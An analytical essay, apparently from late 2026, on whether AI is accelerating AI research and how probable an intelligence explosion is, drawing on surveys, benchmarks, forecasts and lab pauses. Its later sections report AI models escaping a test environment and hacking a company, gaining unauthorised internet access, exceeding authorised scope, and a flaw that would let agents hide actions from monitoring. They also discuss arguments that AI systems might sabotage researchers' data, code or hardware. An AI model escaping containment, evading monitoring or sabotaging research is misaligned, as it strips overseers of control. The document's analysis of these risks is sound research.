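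In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. He guesses that the final jump came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Researchers wouldn't spend this much on something useless, although they were spending their employer's money at a company that wants them to use AI.

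### Do researchers get more done?

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds large gains plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

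People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or barred on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much today's tools help. Its finding that developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 is more likely to still hold, because better tools don't make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them. If Anthropic's employees overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. This correction is only illustrative, since people might misjudge a large gain quite differently from a small loss.

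Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, as part of its case about the dangers of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and the coarse answer options. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before doing all of it. That objection seems right, since a laboratory could double its pace while people still make the important decisions.

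### Why one fast step may hardly matter

Suppose that an experiment takes a researcher ten days from start to finish, and that AI then makes the coding 50 times faster.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the experiment | 1 | 1 |
| Writing the code | 4 | 0.08 |
| Running it on the company's chips | 3 | 3 |
| Checking and interpreting the results | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6.08 |

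The whole process is only 1.6 times faster. Even if the code took no time, six days would remain, and the process would be less than 1.7 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole.

Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it. Claude can do some of the reviewing, but Anthropic calculates that an automatic Claude review of every change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

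The example is pessimistic in assuming that researchers keep working the same way. If code takes almost no time to write, they can prepare several experiments at once, or write more elaborate ones that get more information from the same chips. How much this helps depends on whether compute and labour can replace each other, which remains uncertain.

The table also shows why the effect of AI could grow quickly later on. Each step that AI speeds up means that speeding up the next one increases the overall pace by more. If AI now halved the six remaining days, the total would fall to 3.08 days, and research would be more than three times as fast as at the start. If the coding still took four days, the same improvement would only cut the total from ten days to seven.

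Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because people could spend nearly all their time setting directions, which is only a few per cent of the work. This doesn't follow, because the speedup would have a limit and compounding growth doesn't. If setting directions is 5% of the original work and people get no faster at it, research can become at most 20 times faster. That would be an enormous change, but to go further, AI would have to help with the last 5% as well.

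### Has progress as a whole sped up?

If AI were greatly accelerating research, new models should be improving faster than before. The most convenient check is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Like the change in time horizons, this speedup came before AI was doing much research. The pace has been steady since then: with data up to September 2026, Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Epoch's *Data Insights* (2026) gives Astra, the current leader, a score of 166, which is 16 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier.

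Ordinary growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency is enough to explain that pace, without any extra speedup from AI doing research. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it adds 9 to 10.5 points. If better algorithms also make training three times as efficient each year, as one estimate from before coding agents suggests, they add another 7. The total is 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than Epoch has observed.

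A large acceleration would probably show up in this index. If AI had doubled the speed of algorithmic progress and kept it there, the index would be rising by about 7 more points a year, or roughly 50% faster. A 20% acceleration would add only 1.5 points a year, too little to detect when the three leading models are two points apart. A slowdown in the growth of training compute could also hide a real gain from AI, and there is too little public data after 2024 to rule one out.

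Recent help from AI may also not have reached the index yet. Training and testing a new model takes months, and the share of research that Claude leads was below 1% as recently as February. The models that companies released by September reflect only part of whatever AI contributed over the summer. The steady slope is good evidence against a large acceleration in 2025 and early 2026, but learning much about the second half of 2026 will take another year of releases.

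### How far is the feedback from sustaining itself?

A self-sustaining acceleration requires much more than a visible effect. Even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported works out to only 9% per ECI point, below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15%. If the true gain was 2.7-fold, the figure is about 6%, and the range in METR's survey gives 2% to 4%. These figures may still be too high as estimates of research speedup, because they concern engineers' output, and research also needs chips.

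OpenAI's spending provides a rough check that doesn't rely on researchers' opinions of their own productivity. The median researcher uses $600 worth of agents a day, or $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. If a researcher costs $1 million a year and salaries make up about a third of research costs, as in an estimate for training models that Cunningham and colleagues cite, then the research budget is about $3 million per researcher, and agents account for 5% of it. Under the formula that links spending to feedback, agents would have to account for at least half to reach the threshold. The salary is a guess, and the chart may leave out agents that no individual researcher controls, but the 5% estimate would have to be ten times too low to change the conclusion.

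However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, we can't tell whether it rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.2% to 20%. Cunningham and colleagues treat the growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to researchers, and they expect the gain in research productivity per ECI point to be rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

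The same growth could also mean that *r*, the returns to research effort, has fallen below the calculation's value of 1. That would follow if agents have recently made effort grow much faster than before and progress hasn't sped up in response. Either the agents add less than their cost suggests or the remaining ideas have become harder to find. In both cases, feedback would have to be stronger elsewhere to reach the threshold. A delay between research and results would also explain the figures, so a fall in *r* is only a possibility until there are a few more releases to judge by.

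An acceleration could also begin and then run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot quickly picks the low fruit, but people still have to climb for the rest. In this analogy, a new model quickly makes the improvements that are easy to find and check, and progress then slows until the next model can make harder ones. Whether the acceleration lasts depends on how much harder the improvements are that each new model can make, and on whether they help to build the next model.

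The easy gains may also be limited to one kind of work. AI could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, because a computer can score every attempt, while learning little about work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to speed up progress in such "narrow" abilities than across the board. This could bring rapid advances in mathematics and software but slow progress elsewhere. They also point out that a narrow system might find a method that extends the gains to other work, such as a way for models to go on learning after their release.

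In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that might cause an acceleration to fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation excludes little because it measures the recent past with poor data, and the quantity it measures has probably been rising.

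*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track how their researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes on capital such as chips, because benchmarks may not reflect what happens inside a laboratory. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports collecting such data but says this is unlikely to settle the argument. People who expect a plateau and people who expect an explosion make different assumptions about how AI research works, so each side can interpret the same figures as consistent with its view.

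Most of the evidence so far fits two views. One is that human judgement and scarce chips will always hold research back, and the other is that feedback is building towards a threshold it has not yet reached. On either view, we would expect AI to write most of the code while the ECI climbs at its usual rate. The views differ on the productivity gain from each new model. If bottlenecks dominate, that gain should shrink as AI finishes taking over the easy work, but if a threshold lies ahead, it should keep growing towards 15% per point. A company that measured the gain carefully could see this growth before the ECI began to rise faster.

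## Could people, or the AI systems themselves, prevent it?

If AI's contribution to research is approaching a threshold, the people who run the laboratories could notice and stop. Chalmers's argument allows for this, because each of its premises holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers reasons that anyone who can do something, wants to enough, and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. *Motivational* defeaters are cases where nobody wants to build more intelligent systems, or where someone prevents it. *Situational* defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war.

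This qualification doesn't make the conclusion trivial. If well-funded laboratories tried for centuries to build AI++ without hindrance and never got far beyond the best human, no defeater would explain the failure, so at least one premise would be false. If a treaty ended the research instead, every premise could be true although AI++ never arrived. Some cases are unclear. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count as either an unfavourable circumstance or a missing capacity. To decide whether to expect AI++, we also need to judge how likely defeaters are.

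Chalmers can't rule out a global war or a nanotechnology accident that ends technological progress, and he adds that AI systems might cause such a disaster themselves. The damage would have to last, though, because his timetable is long enough that it might still hold if a war set computing back ten years. He also expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+.

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle, apparently mainly because he finds the others manageable. But a change of motivation also requires no catastrophe and could come at any stage, from the first human-level AI to the last step before AI++.

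### Would governments stop it?

Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI+. They agreed that it would not, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built AI+ first.

This reasoning describes an arms race, but the legal scholar Peter Salib suggests in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that AI development may be closer to what game theorists call a stag hunt. The table gives each outcome an invented score for one country, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

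| Outcome | Arms race | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This country builds, its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| This country holds back, its rival builds | 1 | 1 |

In the arms race, a country does better by building, whatever its rival does. In the stag hunt, with these scores, it does best to hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The stag hunt is the better model if AI++ would endanger whoever built it. Even then, a country needs some way to check what its rival is doing, and Salib doubts that either side would believe the other's promises without one.

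The talks between the United States and China have not produced such a check. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models. But when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

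Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. Neither the dialogue nor this understanding limits the training of new models, so the two countries had by then announced cooperation but had not stopped or delayed development. They expected their leaders to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

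Trump also told the Shenzhen summit that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" of the technology. At home, he and six technology executives had signed a White House accord in September, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. None of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. In late November, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. That would be active prevention in Chalmers's sense, but Congress has not done either so far.

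### What the companies paused

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI later said it had restarted that run on 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

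In September, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents attack its defences, then repaired the weaknesses they found.

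The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so halting all progress for those 25 days would have prevented a gain of about one point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

The new safeguards could slow OpenAI down for longer than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model increases the computing power needed to run it by roughly 20%. But a company whose computing power triples every year gains 20% more computing power in about two months.

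Anthropic's measures were also partial and temporary. In August, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators could warn that progress was dangerously fast, but slowing it would depend on the other two proposals, which had not been adopted.

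OpenAI went further with one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release does not prevent a model from being used for research inside the laboratory, which is where an intelligence explosion would begin.

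### Would an AI system refuse to build its successor?

Chalmers suggests that AI+ systems might decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they realise that doing so is not in their interests. Designing them to refuse may not be reliable. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) argues that a machine with a built-in "revulsion" to self-improvement could look for ways to get the same benefits without triggering it.

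Salib argues for the second kind. Many people fear that an AI system more capable than they are, with different goals, would take resources they need or destroy them. He thinks a capable AI system would have the same reason to fear its own successor. (He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.)

An AI system may not be able to avoid the danger by copying its goals into its successor. Salib's example is a system whose goal is to make paper clips. If each system values only the clips it makes itself, a successor with the same goal will compete with the first system for steel. If the shared goal covers all clips, whichever system makes them, training can still go wrong, because a system may learn to value something that merely accompanied success. The first system might learn to value bending metal into clips, and its successor might learn to value casting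 them.

Something similar happened in a real experiment that Salib cites. Researchers trained an AI system to open locked chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

Whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and making a successor share its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in order of difficulty. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody knows how to guarantee a successor's goals. A system would therefore recognise the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could do so safely. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

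Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). But he assumed that an AI system can improve itself only by employing other AI systems with narrower goals, and Salib's argument doesn't depend on that assumption.

The record up to late 2026 gives Salib's prediction little support. He reports that GPT-4 could already explain the danger, yet much more capable models now do a large share of the work of building their successors. He could reply that these models don't have settled goals of their own, or that they are not yet at human level in his sense. If so, his argument remains untested, but AI systems can also do a lot to speed up research before it applies to them.

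*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view, that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being more intelligent helps with almost any goal. Both sides can accept that greater ability is useful and that a successor's goals are uncertain, so the question is whether the gain outweighs the risk.

Let *V* be how much of its goal a system expects to achieve without a successor, and *W* how much a successor with the same goal would achieve. Suppose a successor with different goals would achieve none of it. If *p* is the probability that the successor shares the goal, building it is worthwhile when

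*p* > *V*/*W*.

If the successor would achieve twice as much, the system needs to be more than 50% confident that the successor would share its goals. If it would achieve a hundred times as much, anything over 1% is enough. Doubt about the successor's goals is therefore not a sufficient reason to refuse to build it, and a very ambitious system might build a successor that probably wouldn't share its goals.

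Competition makes the gamble more attractive. Salib points out that people will probably stop running old models once they have better ones, which he treats as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. But a system that couldn't obstruct that research would expect people to replace it anyway, which makes *V* small. It might then prefer a successor of its own design to one that people designed.

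Some improvements would also carry little risk. A system that rewrites its code to do the same calculations in less time should keep the same goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively safe improvement, but he thinks a system might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice. Speeding up code doesn't require a factory, so a system that refused to retrain itself could still take part in a speed explosion.

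### Is one willing system enough?

Even if most AI+ systems refused to create more intelligent successors, a single one that greatly valued doing so might start an explosion. Chalmers thinks this may well be correct if the willing system is the first AI+. If other AI+ systems come before it, they might be able to control it and block the path to AI++.

Salib also thinks AI systems could resist together. They might show one another their code to prove that they will keep an agreement, or predict what exact copies of themselves will do. There may also be only a few of them at first, and small groups cooperate more easily. To stop people from building a willing system, they could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware.

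Such sabotage is plausible. In October 2026, METR and the research group Redwood reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But if AI systems prevented an explosion this way, people would already have lost control of AI research.

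Developers choose which AI systems to keep before those systems can resist. A company that wants help with research has a strong reason to retrain a model that refuses, or to use a different one. This selection favours willing systems, so refusal is a much weaker obstacle than it would be if AI systems emerged without anyone choosing them.

### Delay and permanent prevention

Delaying an explosion is much easier than preventing it permanently, because a ban that eventually fails can still delay it. Suppose ten projects could build AI++ and each has an independent 1% chance per year of breaking a ban. The ban would have a 90% chance of surviving the first year but only a 5% chance of surviving thirty. If a single authority controlled all the necessary chips and had the same 1% yearly chance of failing, the ban would have a 74% chance of lasting thirty years. Permanent prevention therefore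 requires far more central control than governments agreed to in 2026.

The companies paused to make their work safe to continue, not to end it permanently, and OpenAI resumed training as soon as it was satisfied with its repairs. The pauses show that a company can interrupt its own work for weeks when it sees a specific danger. They are very little evidence that a company would give up its lead for years, and no evidence that its rivals would do the same.

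A delay could still prevent an intelligence explosion permanently if it changed which AI+ came first. With more time, developers might learn to build one that didn't want more intelligent successors and could stop anyone else from creating them. But everyone would then depend on that system's continued restraint, and its developers would have had to get its goals right without any experience of AI+.

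## What probability does an intelligence explosion deserve?

A probability for an intelligence explosion has to account for every step from human-level AI to AI++, and for the chance that a defeater intervenes. Hardly any published estimates do this. Most forecasters have answered a narrower question, such as when AI will match human experts, and other people quote their answers as if they were about the explosion.

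### What the published forecasts are about

In 2010, Chalmers wrote that his credence in human-level AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half". He gave no figure there for AI+ or AI++.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This standard is far above Chalmers's human-level AI and probably amounts to AI+. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers' combined answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

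In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers how soon AI that can do most jobs as well as a typical person would lead to AI that greatly surpasses everyone in most jobs. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. In the first AI Impacts survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of meeting the survey's standard, and a 20% chance of explosive technological progress in the same two years.

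AI Impacts also asked how likely the explosion argument is to be broadly correct. In the survey's version, once AI does nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

More recent forecasts mostly concern earlier steps or the speed of research:

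- Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that AI has fully automated AI research. They give a 60% chance that more than three years of progress will then take less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress will.
- The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.
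- On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,900 people had made forecasts for the "first general AI system" by July 2026, and their combined date was October 2032. For a "weakly general" system it was August 2028.
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 when an AI system would build its successor without human involvement. The Decoder reported his figures as about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.
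- The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

The table sorts these forecasts by how far along the path to AI++ they go.

| Event | Forecaster | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level AI | Chalmers, 2010 | over 50% before 2100 |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | *My AI Opinions* | 50% by 2034 |
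| "First general AI system" | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Experts agree that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | 80% before 2100 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| AI builds its successor unaided | Clark, May 2026 | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Over three years of progress in under a year, after full automation | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 60% |
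| Over ten years of progress in under a year, after full automation | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 20% |
| AI vastly better than people at all tasks, two years after it surpasses them | AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% |
| AI that greatly surpasses everyone in most jobs, thirty years after human-level AI | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 75% |

Only the last two rows come close to AI++, and even "greatly surpasses" may fall well short of the gap between a human and a mouse. The probability also depends heavily on the time allowed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 10% for two years and 75% for thirty, and Chalmers's argument allows decades. Two people who disagree about whether an explosion is likely may therefore expect the same future but have different periods in mind.

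We can combine forecasts of different steps, though only roughly. If Clark is right that there is a 60% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, and Davidson and Houlden are right about what would follow, the chance of a burst of more than ten years' progress beginning by then is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. Clark's 60% covers only automation, and an explosion might not follow, because an AI system could build its successor unaided and make it only slightly better than itself. In a pilot survey on this kind of link, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how much progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few to settle anything, but a larger survey of this kind would be more useful than another set of dates for AGI.

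### How much the wording and the respondents matter

AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. But in the latest survey they are 56 years apart, 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and framing may explain some of it. Quoting 2042 as the date researchers expect therefore requires a reason to reject 2098.

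Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the online publication Cybernews, 26% thought recursive self-improvement already existed, while 3% thought it never would. Only 6% thought superintelligence existed. The survey described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Some of the 26% probably had in mind the coding agents that companies already use.

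The choice of respondents also affects the estimates. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues, and 10% replied. It thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, so they predate AI writing most of the code at those companies. Clark knows far more about current systems, but he co-founded a company that sells them.

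### What failed dates tell us

Good gave 2000 as the date for an ultraintelligent machine, and in 1996 Yudkowsky gave 2021 as the date for a singularity. Both dates have passed. Chalmers notes that in later work Yudkowsky endorsed neither the 2021 date nor the extrapolation of hardware trends behind it.

Failures like these count against the forecasters' methods more than against the event. Suppose that in 1965 you thought there was a 50% chance that AI++ would arrive within the next 200 years, with every year equally likely, and a 50% chance that it never would. By 2026, 61 of those years have passed without it, so your credence that it will arrive should have fallen from 50% to 41%. If you had expected it within 40 years or not at all, your credence should have fallen to zero.

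Forecasters have also predicted dates that were too late. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but GPT-6 Astra probably meets a generous version of that standard after 16 years. The AI Impacts date moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024. The record is a good reason to be uncertain about dates, but it doesn't show that AI always arrives later than people predict.

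### The forecasts of November 2026

The largest recent change in expectations followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index had risen steadily up to September, with no sign of this acceleration. METR had access to non-public information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

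The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, or roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

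According to the second half of the post's title, the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all. But the 35% to 65% estimate is for something like AI+, and AI++ would require much more.

They reached similar dates by several methods. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Some of these start from METR's estimate, one from reported gains in productivity, and another from Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does. The agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because several of the methods will be wrong together if Anthropic's staff and models overestimate AI's contribution. Tom Davidson's simple model, which they also use, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress keeps accelerating by itself.

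The group's forecasts have also changed direction. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Eli Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. It is sensible to revise forecasts in response to evidence, but the latest dates will probably move again.

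Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, drew a different conclusion from the same report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. She says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will compound is the main point in dispute.

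In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz notes that "timelines" can refer to a capability, an effect on the physical world, the point at which people lose control, or human extinction, and each has its own date.

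The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks with clear answers. He says the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. This doesn't contradict METR's assessment of Anthropic, because researchers could get through their work much faster by giving AI thousands of short tasks, even if it failed at most long ones. But the slower growth weakens the case for extrapolating from short tasks to a system that needs no researchers.

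### Building a number in four steps

Since the published forecasts stop short of AI++ or use different time limits, we have to build the number ourselves. Chalmers's premises suggest four values:

- 0.8 for human-level AI this century
- 0.9 for AI+, given human-level AI
- 0.3 for AI++ within decades, given AI+
- 0.7 for no defeater at any stage

The first three assume that no defeater intervenes. Multiplying all four gives

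0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.15,

or about 15%. These values are illustrative, so it is more useful to see what happens when we change them one at a time.

| Value we change | Range | Resulting probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level AI | 0.5 to 1 | 9% to 19% |
| AI+ | 0.7 to 1 | 12% to 17% |
| AI++ | 0.03 to 0.7 | 1.5% to 35% |
| No defeater | 0.4 to 0.95 | 9% to 21% |

The step from AI+ to AI++ affects the result far more than the others. With the other three values fixed, the result is almost exactly half the probability we assign to this step. Most public argument is about when human-level AI will arrive, but even certainty that it will arrive this century would only raise the result from 15% to 19%.

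A probability of 0.03 seems too low. It would mean being almost certain that AI+ systems, working for decades, would fail to produce systems far more capable than themselves. Published estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, lie on both sides of 1, and if *r* is slightly below 1, the many new chips that could be built in thirty years might make up the difference.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) offer some support for a high value in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they define an explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, which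 needn't reach AI++. A value of 0.7 would require confidence that returns will hold up at levels of ability nobody has studied, and that the resulting efficiency will turn into intelligence.

A value between 0.1 and 0.6 is easier to defend, and gives a total between 5% and 30%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the second and third steps together at 75%, and using that figure for both steps raises the total to 42%. But the superintelligence they considered only had to greatly surpass people in most jobs.

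### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, and he won the nomination. Yudkowsky later cited this as an example of what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a tiny product. One surprising result doesn't show that 2% was wrong, but the method can make almost anything look unlikely, since even ten stages at 90% each multiply to only 35%.

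People commit the fallacy partly because they forget how much they would learn from the success of the earlier stages. Suppose a project has three stages and is either easy, with a 90% chance of success at each stage, or hard, with a 10% chance. If we think easy and hard are equally likely, each stage on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Success at the first stage is strong evidence that the project is easy, so it raises the second stage's chance to 82%. If the second stage also succeeds, the third has an 89% chance.

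The probability for AI++ should therefore be the one we would give after seeing AI+ arrive. By then, machine learning would have taken AI across the whole human range, which would be a reason to expect further progress. But AI+'s arrival might not raise the probability. If it came only after companies had spent a large share of the world's income on chips, it would also be evidence that further gains were expensive.

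The likelihood of defeaters also depends on the other steps. Governments would have far less time to react to a process that took weeks than to one that took twenty years, but a sudden acceleration could also frighten them into acting. Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's figures by calling for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A single value of 0.7 has to average over all these cases.

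Another cause of the fallacy is overlooking alternative routes. Suppose there is a 15% chance that better software alone takes AI+ to AI++ and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that new chips and factories complete the process within thirty years. The total is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 32%. Someone who considered only software would have given this third step 15%, about half as much. Alternative routes to the earlier steps matter less. An explosion may not need human-level AI first, but that step already has a probability of 80%, so bypassing it can't add much.

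Staged estimates are still worth making despite these problems, because judging a scenario as a whole has the opposite bias. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario can't happen unless the first group's does. Detail can likewise make a story about AI systems that improve themselves until they cure every disease seem probable.

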